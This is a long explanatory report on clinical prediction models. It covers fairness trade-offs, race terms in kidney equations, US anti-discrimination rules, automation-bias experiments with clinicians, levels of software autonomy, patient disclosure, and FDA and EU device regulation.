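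Disability organizations objected and lawyers threatened to go to court. On 25 March NICE changed the guideline to say that doctors should not use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and should assess these patients individually instead. The scale did not change and remained in use for the older patients it was meant for.

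Some blanket decisions involved no score. A GP practice in south Wales wrote to seriously ill patients asking them to agree to DNR orders, and some care providers reported that doctors had proposed orders for whole groups of disabled residents. NHS England told doctors in April that blanket policies were inappropriate, whether based on a medical condition, disability or age.

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services in England, later surveyed social care providers for its report *Protect, respect, connect* (2021). Providers said that 508 (5.2%) of the 9,679 DNR decisions made since 17 March 2020 had not been discussed with the person, a relative or a carer. That figure doesn't show how many of the decisions were based on disability, and a doctor can decide for a whole group before any discussion takes place. But it suggests that hundreds of people had DNR orders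 without the conversation that the Court of Appeal had required in the Tracey case.

A threshold applied to everyone can also disadvantage one group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites American research on the starting age for breast cancer screening. To detect cancer at similar rates, screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black patients than for white patients.

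### Equal calibration or equal error rates

An auditor might reasonably want a model to predict risk correctly in every group, miss the same share of sick people in each, and wrongly flag the same share of healthy people in each. When groups differ in their overall risk, a model generally can't do all three.

In the invented example below, a model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 40%, and both figures are exactly right in both groups. The hospital flags patients for treatment if their risk is 40%.

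| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given a 40% risk | 500, of whom 200 have the outcome | 200, of whom 80 have the outcome |
| Patients given a 10% risk | 500, of whom 50 have the outcome | 800, of whom 80 have the outcome |
| Overall risk | 25% | 16% |
| Flagged, among patients who have the outcome | 200 of 250 (80%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Flagged, among patients who do not | 300 of 750 (40%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |

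The model misses half of the patients in group B who needed treatment but only a fifth of those in group A, because more of group B's cases occur among people whose individual risk is low.

Suppose the hospital insists on equal error rates. Let r be a group's overall risk, s the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and f the share of patients without it whom the model flags. Then

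risk among flagged patients = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With s at 80% and f at 40% in both groups, the risk among flagged patients is 40% in group A but 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.336), or 28%, in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated in both groups, its average among people who have the outcome and its average among people who don't can both match across the groups only if the groups have the same overall risk or the predictions are perfect.

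For most treatment decisions, calibration within each group seems the better requirement. If a treatment's benefits and harms are the same for two patients, the same risk threshold should apply to both. Equalizing the error rates in the example would mean treating some people in group B who have a 10% risk while refusing treatment to people in group A who have the same risk.

Calibration still isn't enough. Suppose another group has an overall risk of 25%, and its test results are missing, so the model gives everyone 25%. Those predictions are calibrated, but if the hospital only treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 30%, it would treat nobody in the group and miss all of its cases. Checking the error rates would reveal this. If the recorded outcome is the wrong one, as cost was, a model can satisfy either requirement and still be unfair.

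### Should race, sex or age stay in the formula?

Leaving the group term out of a model can make its predictions wrong for everyone, which is the case for keeping it. Suppose that patients who are otherwise alike have a 10% risk in one group and a 20% risk in another of equal size. Without the group term, the model predicts a 15% risk for them all. If the treatment threshold is 12%, everyone in the lower-risk group gets treatment they don't need, and if it is 18%, everyone in the higher-risk group misses treatment they need.

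Whether to include sex in a model is often an easier question than whether to include race. Women usually have less muscle than men and therefore produce less creatinine, so a woman's kidneys can be working worse than a man's at the same creatinine level. The original MELD formula used creatinine but not sex, and it tended to underestimate women's need for a liver transplant. MELD 3.0 partly corrects this by adding 1.33 points for women.

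Race is harder to defend as an input because it is a social category that stands in for something else. Hospitals record it inconsistently, and people with parents of different races don't fit a yes-or-no multiplier. In the kidney example, the same person's estimate would be 18 or 20.9 depending on the race recorded. A race term can also lead doctors to offer a group less care because of the effects of the care it received in the past. An American calculator used to give Black and Hispanic women lower estimates of their chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, which could discourage doctors from offering them the attempt. Its developers removed race and ethnicity in 2021.

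Removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function did not make it equally accurate for everyone. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared estimates with directly measured kidney function in *New creatinine- and cystatin C–based equations to estimate GFR without race*. The table gives the median errors.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
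| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues from such data that the 2009 equation was fairer, because a given estimate meant nearly the same true kidney function in both groups. The gap between the groups' errors was smaller with that equation (3.2 units) than with the 2021 one (7.5 units). But the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, whereas the 2021 equation underestimates it.

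Underestimating a patient's kidney function can help or harm them, depending on the decision. It leads to earlier referral and placement on the transplant list, but it can also lead doctors to reduce a drug dose unnecessarily. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues with 340 Black patients from early cancer drug trials. Deleting the race term from the 2009 equation increased the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need a lower dose by 61% to 163%, depending on which of ten drugs was considered. Underdosing could let a cancer grow, and exclusion from trials would leave even less evidence about how drugs work in Black patients.

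That simulation probably overstates the effect of current practice, because deleting the term lowers estimates more than refitting the equation does. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient* tested the 2021 equation on 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic and on 10,000 simulated patients, and found minimal changes in drug dosing and eligibility.

A better remedy is to measure whatever race was standing in for. Cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that equations using both markers, without race, were more accurate than those using creatinine alone and had smaller differences between racial groups. For warfarin, the equivalent is to test for the additional gene variants. Until a better measurement is available, developers should check how removing a term affects each decision that uses the result, because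 the same change can help a patient get a kidney but also lead to a reduced dose of chemotherapy.

### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The relevant provision, § 92.210, requires hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations to:

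- avoid discriminating through their use of these tools
- make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the protected characteristics
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify

The definition includes tools that are not automated. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, equations and calculators among them, so the definition covers a kidney equation as well as a neural network. The duties apply to whoever uses the tool in care, not to the company that sells it.

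The HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains what counts as reasonable. A large hospital with an IT department has to do more than a small practice. Hospitals can ask vendors which inputs a tool uses, audit its results, train staff to override it, or stop using it. A hospital that kept the race-adjusted kidney equation would have to ensure that Black patients did not get fewer referrals or transplant listings as a result. The letter also warns about triage flowcharts that screen out disabled people without an individual assessment, as NICE's first guideline risked doing. The letter treats race as a more suspect input than age, which more often has a clinical purpose.

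The rule doesn't ban race, sex or age from formulas, but according to *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, some organizations that commented on the proposal worried that it could limit their efforts to reduce health disparities.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so a hospital searching for tools that use race would not have found the cost model. The general ban could still apply to that model, but the hospital would first have to discover the problem. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) calls for audits of high-risk tools, attention to discrimination through proxies, and standard guidance.

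Section 92.210 is still in force in late 2026. The general ban took effect on 5 July 2024 and the other two duties on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include § 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule stands. The department said it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age and disability.

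Enforcement against algorithms is much less certain. By spring 2025 HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and was reorganizing, which left its intentions unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. The department appears not to have announced any action under § 92.210 since then. Its civil rights office has used Section 1557 for other purposes. In September 2026, for example, it found that Duke University's medical school had discriminated in admissions, as it announced in *HHS OCR Releases Findings of Civil Rights Investigation into Duke* (2026).

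A change to a related law may weaken the protection further. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will now pursue only intentional discrimination under Title VI, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

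LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, points out that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from that law, so HHS may read § 92.210 the same way. If it does, the cost model would be harder to challenge than a formula with an explicit race term, because its designers left race out and nobody appears to have intended its effect on Black patients.

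## Does a clinician's final say keep the decision safe?

The US health department suggested that hospitals train staff to override prediction tools, as one way to keep the tools from discriminating. Most policy on clinical prediction models relies on this safeguard, which assumes that a clinician who can overrule a model will notice when it is wrong. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which clinicians keep all authority over decisions and see the software's output either from the start or after forming a first opinion.

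Experiments only partly support the assumption that a clinician's final say keeps the decision safe. Clinicians correct some of a model's errors, but they also make mistakes they would have avoided alone because they follow wrong predictions, and they sometimes disregard correct ones.

### What a useful veto requires

To catch a model's error, a clinician needs:

- enough knowledge of the patient and the disease to form an opinion without the model
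- time to compare that opinion with the prediction
- some view of the grounds for the prediction
- freedom to disagree

Relying on a model can erode the knowledge needed to check it. Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ethical Pitfalls in AI-Based Predictive Models in Surgery* that surgeons may lose skill if they depend too much on algorithms. They suggest adding software that warns the surgeon when a patient is unlike those in the model's data.

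Time is often short. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, putting a human in the loop isn't enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors, have no time to question the output or face too many recommendations. Utah officials have tried to turn this into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation from 24 November under which a licensed clinician must evaluate each output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five arrangements that would not count as meaningful review:

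- checking only a sample of outputs
- checking after the output has reached the patient
- confirming only that the software ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information

By this standard, there would be no meaningful review in the later phases of Doctronic's prescription pilot, when doctors check only some of the renewals.

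Clinicians' ability to review the grounds for a prediction is important enough to be a criterion in American device law, but their freedom to disagree with the prediction is harder to guarantee. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that a nominally advisory recommendation can still determine who is eligible for an operation if surgeons routinely defer to it or the hospital makes it difficult to depart from.

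Fear of being sued may also discourage clinicians from disagreeing with a model. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but this fell to 48.8% when participants were told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who wrongly overrules a model may therefore look worse than one who makes the same mistake without AI. The Utah draft would stop hospitals from requiring the use of a tool as a condition of employment, but doctors could still fear being sued for overruling it.

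### Correct forecasts that changed no decisions

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, tested how cancer specialists respond to a correct forecast. The researchers described three hypothetical patients with advanced lung cancer to 51 American oncologists. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy and said whether they would discuss future care with the patient and whether they would refer the patient to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress. They then saw a forecast, supposedly from a machine learning algorithm, and answered again.

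The researchers wrote the forecasts to match an adjusted version of an established lung cancer index. They randomized whether an oncologist saw a range in months, a comparison with the oncologist's other patients, or both. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of the index.

| What the oncologist saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 54.9% |
| Comparison with other patients only | 56.8% |
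| Range in months only | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

Across all three formats, accuracy rose by 20.9 percentage points, to 75.8%, but only 1.3% of the recommendations about discussing future care (two of 153) and 0.7% of those about palliative care (one of 153) changed.

The accuracy result largely measures whether the oncologists moved their estimates towards the forecast they were shown. One forecast was 18 to 24 months, and any estimate in that range counted as accurate. Since every forecast was right, the experiment can't show whether the oncologists would have resisted a wrong one.

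The unchanged decisions don't prove that doctors ignored the forecasts either. Guidelines recommend both steps for all patients with cancer this advanced. For the patient with the worst prognosis, 98% of oncologists already planned to discuss future care, so a forecast could hardly raise that share. For the patient with the best prognosis, only 43.1% would refer to palliative care, but a forecast of three years' survival gives a doctor little reason to change that decision. A harder test would use patients whose doctors are too optimistic and would act differently if they had an accurate forecast. The SUPPORT trial ran such a test with real patients in the 1990s, and its forecasts did not change care.

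### Following wrong predictions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. To measure it, researchers have to deliberately show clinicians wrong predictions.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians in nine American states on cases from real patients hospitalised because they could not breathe adequately. Each patient could have none, one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each clinician judged three cases unaided and then six with help from a model, which was wrong about at least one condition in three of the six.

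For the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Those who saw the wrong predictions were right 50% of the time, which is about one extra mistake in every eight decisions. The clinicians had the patient's history, blood results and chest X-ray, so they had the information to disagree.

For about half of the clinicians, the software hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it also made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated than when they worked without a model. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. In acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment. The researchers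 used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A hospital wouldn't have those, so its software would hide fewer of the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

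| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading in the experiment came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. The experiment also tested diagnosis, not treatment. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their readings wrong, but they still did much better than the others. This supports the idea that independent knowledge protects against automation bias.

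Doctors may not learn from such mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, software wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and later judged the drug to be more effective for them, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. The extra doses may have made the label seem correct, much as withdrawing life support can make a poor prognosis seem correct.

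### Do explanations help?

There is only weak evidence that seeing why a model made a prediction helps doctors spot a bad one. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect. In the experiments it describes on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Evans (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive on whether explanations make software more useful or trusted.

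However, Parikh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with chest images in which explanations modestly improved clinicians' accuracy even when the predictions were biased. Even if explaining a wrong prediction helps, a clinician can still do worse with it than with no prediction.

An explanation shows how a model reached its number, but the number can still be wrong because of something the calculation leaves out. The table of weights for SORT, the surgical risk score, fully explains a predicted 3.2% risk of death. A surgeon could check every line and find no mistake, even if the patient's frailty makes the true risk much higher. Explanations are more useful when the stated reason looks wrong to someone with medical knowledge, as with the model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia.

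A simpler measure is to tell users that the software makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples from patients with fictitious diseases, and warnings led them to adopt less of the AI's bias. But a doctor who sees the same warning on every patient's record may stop noticing it.

### Improving bad advice and overruling good advice

In one recent experiment, doctors coped well with poor recommendations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that recommends fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage seemed to disappear for complicated patients, such as those with abnormal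 results in several organ systems.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complicated cases each. The physicians handled one case unaided and the others with one of three kinds of advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
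| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendations alone. They were more likely to choose exactly what the model suggested, whether it was good or bad, but when it was bad, many chose a similar treatment that was better. One physician said the advice felt like being watched, which led to more thought about the patient. The group also did better than unaided physicians, but that difference could be due to chance.

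Less prescriptive advice did not protect physicians' independence in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Some physicians found it confusing to get several conflicting options. These physicians handled errors better than the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, possibly because they could adjust a treatment plan by degrees, while Jabbour's clinicians had to decide yes or no about each drug.

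Doctors can also overrule correct advice. Parikh and colleagues cite work showing that radiologists sometimes trust their own intuition over accurate AI. In their own experiment, 17.7% of estimates were still inaccurate after the oncologists had seen a correct range in months.

For a yes-or-no decision, it is possible to calculate whether a doctor's final say improves accuracy. Let a be the share of the model's advice that is right, c the share of wrong advice that the doctor overrules, and w the share of right advice that the doctor overrules. Then

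share of final decisions that are right = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose a doctor overrules half of a model's wrong advice and a tenth of its right advice. If the model is right 60% of the time, the final decisions are right 74% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, the final decisions are right 86% of the time, which is worse than following the model alone. To improve on the 90% model, the doctor would have to overrule wrong advice at more than nine times the rate of right advice.

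This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A doctor who mostly steps in when a model would wrongly withhold a lifesaving treatment could be worth having even if overall accuracy falls.

### Five levels of autonomy

A clinician's final say means something different when software acts than when it offers a number. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

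| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Supplies information | A risk calculator that displays "3.2%" |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends an action | A prompt suggesting a standard antibiotic |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action, which a clinician must authorize for that patient | A pre-filled order waiting for a signature |
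| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, without authorization for each case | Automatic renewal of a prescription |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts its plan | Software that runs a patient's blood pressure treatment for months |

Starting at A2 on the scale, the software prepares actions that are ready to carry out, so the clinician's authorization has to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Starting at A3, the software can act without that authorization. A level applies to one task in one workflow, not to a product. Doctronic's software is at A2 as long as a physician authorizes every renewal. It would move to A3 in the later phases without any change to the algorithm.

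Liu and Liu say A1 or A2 may remain the right choice, and they don't treat a higher level as progress. They want hospitals to record what each system may do and under what conditions, and to base its authority on evidence from the place where it is used. If the conditions are no longer met, the hospital should reduce or suspend that authority. They also say independent researchers need to test whether different people would assign the same level to the same system, and whether using the scale affects care.

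The level depends on who authorizes the action. The scale describes the software's influence separately, so a low level doesn't mean that the clinician controls the decision. For example, an eGFR result is only information (A0) until a transplant centre's fixed cut-off makes it binding. A doctor who signs 200 pre-filled orders in an hour is formally at A2 but provides little more protection than there would be at A3. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks don't define what degree of review remains meaningful as software becomes more autonomous.

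### Oversight after launch

Reviewing one patient's prediction doesn't show a clinician how the model performs over months. Doctors using the faulty QRISK2 calculator could not have found the error from their own patients, but they might have noticed a pattern if somebody had collected their doubts.

Few hospitals may have a formal way for clinicians to oversee prediction software after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported such oversight. The article doesn't name the review or its authors, so the claim is hard to check. Some studies may also have ended before there was any continuing oversight to report. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, up to about a quarter of all deployments could have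 such oversight and the sample could still include none of them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests testing oversight by recording the clinician's first decision, the software's output and the final decision. Average accuracy can hide the software's effect. If a model helps doctors correct ten decisions in 100 but leads them to change another ten from right to wrong, their accuracy stays the same. The review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The accuracy of their biopsy recommendations was 69.8% before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. Only a record of individual changes could show whether the AI had no influence or had helped and harmed about equally often.

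### Telling patients and asking their consent

Hospitals could tell patients about a model in a general notice, which few people would read, or at the time of the decision. A surgeon might then explain that a formula estimates the risk of death at about 3% but leaves out frailty, and say whether they agree with the estimate.

Asking for consent goes further, because the patient must be able to refuse and the hospital must then decide without the model. Surgical teams can easily do without a risk score, since they can estimate the risk themselves. Doing without a liver allocation score is much harder, because a patient who refused to be scored would have no place in the ranking. Consent is also impractical for calculations that laboratories add to routine blood tests, and doctors can't get it from an unconscious patient.

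Surveys give only indirect evidence of what patients want. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) reports how comfortable 1,488 American adults said they were, in late 2021, with six uses of prediction.

| What the model predicts | Fairly or very comfortable |
|---|---|
| Stroke, in an emergency | 55.8% |
| Colon cancer | 52.3% |
| Sepsis | 50.6% |
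| Eligibility for a kidney transplant | 46.5% |
| Missed appointments | 36.6% |
| Payment of bills | 21.6% |

The survey counted people who answered "somewhat comfortable" as uncomfortable, so its figures understate acceptance. It had no question about whether people wanted to be told about a model or to give consent, but the results suggest that many would care if they knew, especially when a model affects access to treatment. The researchers think people may be more comfortable with clinical models because they assume a clinician's expertise protects them. If so, some of that comfort depends on a safeguard that works less well than patients think.

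Hospitals and legislators are now debating disclosure of AI use. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covers a debate between the chief health information officer of the Mass General Brigham hospital system, the head of the company K Health and a cardiologist from ARPA-H, a US government research agency. RSM's *Health care industry trend watch* (2026) cites an American Medical Association count of 250 health AI bills in 34 states by June, on subjects including disclosure and human review.

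One argument for telling patients that a model was used is that they can't make an informed choice about surgery if they don't know where the risk estimate came from. Ben Hmido and colleagues think that opaque models make this problem worse. A second argument is that people can't challenge a score they have never heard of. Sarah Meredith, who waited two years for a liver, found out about the allocation algorithm by accident. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes that plans for clinical AI include communication with patients and a route to redress. Openness might also increase trust. In the American survey, people who found their health system's privacy policies clear had more than twice the odds of being comfortable with all four clinical models, although people who already trust their hospital may be more inclined to call its policies clear.

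A hospital can reply that models are now so common that patients would get too many notices and ignore them all. Some patients might turn down a useful tool because the word "AI" worries them. Doctors also don't ask permission before consulting a textbook. A signed consent form could help the hospital more than the patient if the hospital later argued that the patient had accepted the risk of a wrong prediction.

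These objections are strongest against notifying patients of every calculation and much weaker when a score changes what a patient is offered. If a surgeon sees a score but would have made the same recommendation without it, there is little to disclose. A patient who is refused an operation or moved down a waiting list because of a score needs to know, since an input may be wrong or the model may not suit them. Doctors in England must normally explain a DNR decision to the patient anyway, and an honest explanation would include any score that influenced it.

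## When does the law treat a regression as a medical device or an AI system?

Suppose a company sells hospitals a logistic regression that runs inside the electronic patient record. Like the Swedish resuscitation score PIHCA, it uses factors such as low blood pressure, sepsis and kidney injury to estimate a patient's chance of surviving CPR with good brain function. Doctors look at the percentage before they discuss a DNR order.

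In the United States, the legal treatment of this software depends mainly on whether a doctor has enough time and information to check the result. Under European device law, it depends mainly on how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient. Under the EU's AI Act, the technique also matters, and it is not yet certain whether logistic regression counts as AI.

### Four criteria in American law

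In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January.

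| Criterion | The resuscitation regression |
|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements | Passes if it uses single results, such as one creatinine level; fails if it uses hourly heart rates |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline | Passes |
| 3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives recommendations about them | Doubtful, because it gives one specific figure |
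| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software | Passes if the doctor has time and the company discloses enough |

None of the criteria mentions regression, machine learning or AI. A regression may meet the fourth more easily because its developer can print the weights, but a simple formula doesn't meet it automatically. The FDA recommends that the company state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how it built and tested the model, and flag any data missing for a given patient.

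In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram is a device because the company doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the data or the variables that most influenced the result. A regression could count as a device for the same reasons if its company kept the weights and data secret. Doctors given a proper description of the resuscitation model's data would learn that patients with DNR orders are largely missing from it.

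The four criteria don't require any evidence that patients do better when doctors use the software.

### What changed in January 2026

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a single, specific output, including a risk score, as a device. The resuscitation regression would therefore have failed the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails this criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion). The FDA also deleted the sentence that ruled out risk scores and included several in its new examples.

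| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA will regulate |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same, but for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, to help plan the operation | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
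| A suggested antibiotic, from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | The same, but also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| A recommended pathway for chronic back pain | A pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

Law firms disagree about what this means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the update incremental overall but says software with a single recommendation can now be "non-device", which it considers a significant departure. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* interprets the cardiovascular example the same way. By contrast, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) agrees that such software still fails the third criterion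 and that the FDA is only choosing not to regulate it.

The guidance supports the second view. A risk score under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, and the FDA could withdraw the policy without a change in the law. The company can sell its score today without FDA authorization, but its legal position is less secure than that of a company whose software meets all four criteria.

Covington sees no fundamental shift in the guidance, while Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation and ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington seems right about decision support as a whole, since most of the FDA's interpretation is unchanged. But the change is large for risk scores, because many that needed authorization under the 2022 guidance no longer do.

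The resuscitation regression most resembles the lung transplant example. Both estimate survival after a treatment, from facts known beforehand, to inform a decision that doctor and patient can discuss. The FDA would therefore probably leave it alone, but there are two doubts:

- **More than one reasonable option.** Enforcement discretion applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, a phrase that Covington notes the FDA has not defined. For many patients, both attempting CPR and withholding it are reasonable. The same is true of having a lung transplant or declining one, though, so the FDA does not seem to apply the condition strictly to risk scores.
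- **Predicting the response to treatment.** Cooley lists software that predicts a patient's response to an intervention among the devices the FDA regulates. Survival after CPR is such a response, but so is survival after a lung transplant, and the guidance's examples include no general category of this kind.

The 2026 guidance also moved the restriction on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. The FDA reasons that a doctor who must act urgently has no time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. According to Covington, the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed, and the agency still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

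Whether the resuscitation regression is a device depends on the use the company intends. Software intended for use during chest compressions would be a device, because the doctor would not have time to check the inputs. The same equation could be exempt if it were intended to help a doctor plan a conversation for the next ward round, when there is time to check them. It would also be a device if the company offered it to patients or relatives, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals.

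Many hospitals build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb for Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb argues that the government should neither regulate these as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Whatever the FDA decides about a score, a hospital that uses it must still comply with Section 1557's ban on discrimination.

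### European device classes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, defines medical devices to include software intended for the prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. It does not exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The resuscitation regression is therefore a device, but its class still has to be determined.

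Device classes run from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the regulation sets the class of software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

| What such a decision may cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Serious deterioration of health, or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

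A low estimate could lead a doctor to withhold CPR from someone who would have survived, so Rule 11, read literally, puts the regression in class III. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group suggests a less strict class, IIa, for software that only informs a decision, even when the patient's condition is critical. In either class, an independent certifier called a notified body must assess the product before the manufacturer can sell it. For most class I devices, the manufacturer can declare compliance itself.

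A hospital that writes the regression for its own patients can avoid certification under certain conditions, for example if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. Some devices approved under the older EU rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class.

### Is logistic regression AI?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies only to AI systems. It defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Recital 12, an introductory passage, says that the definition should not cover simpler traditional software or rules written entirely by people, but it includes machine learning that learns from data how to achieve an objective.

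Logistic regression partly fits both descriptions. Medical researchers have used it for decades, and the finished formula is short enough to work out by hand. But a computer found the weights by learning from past patients' outcomes.

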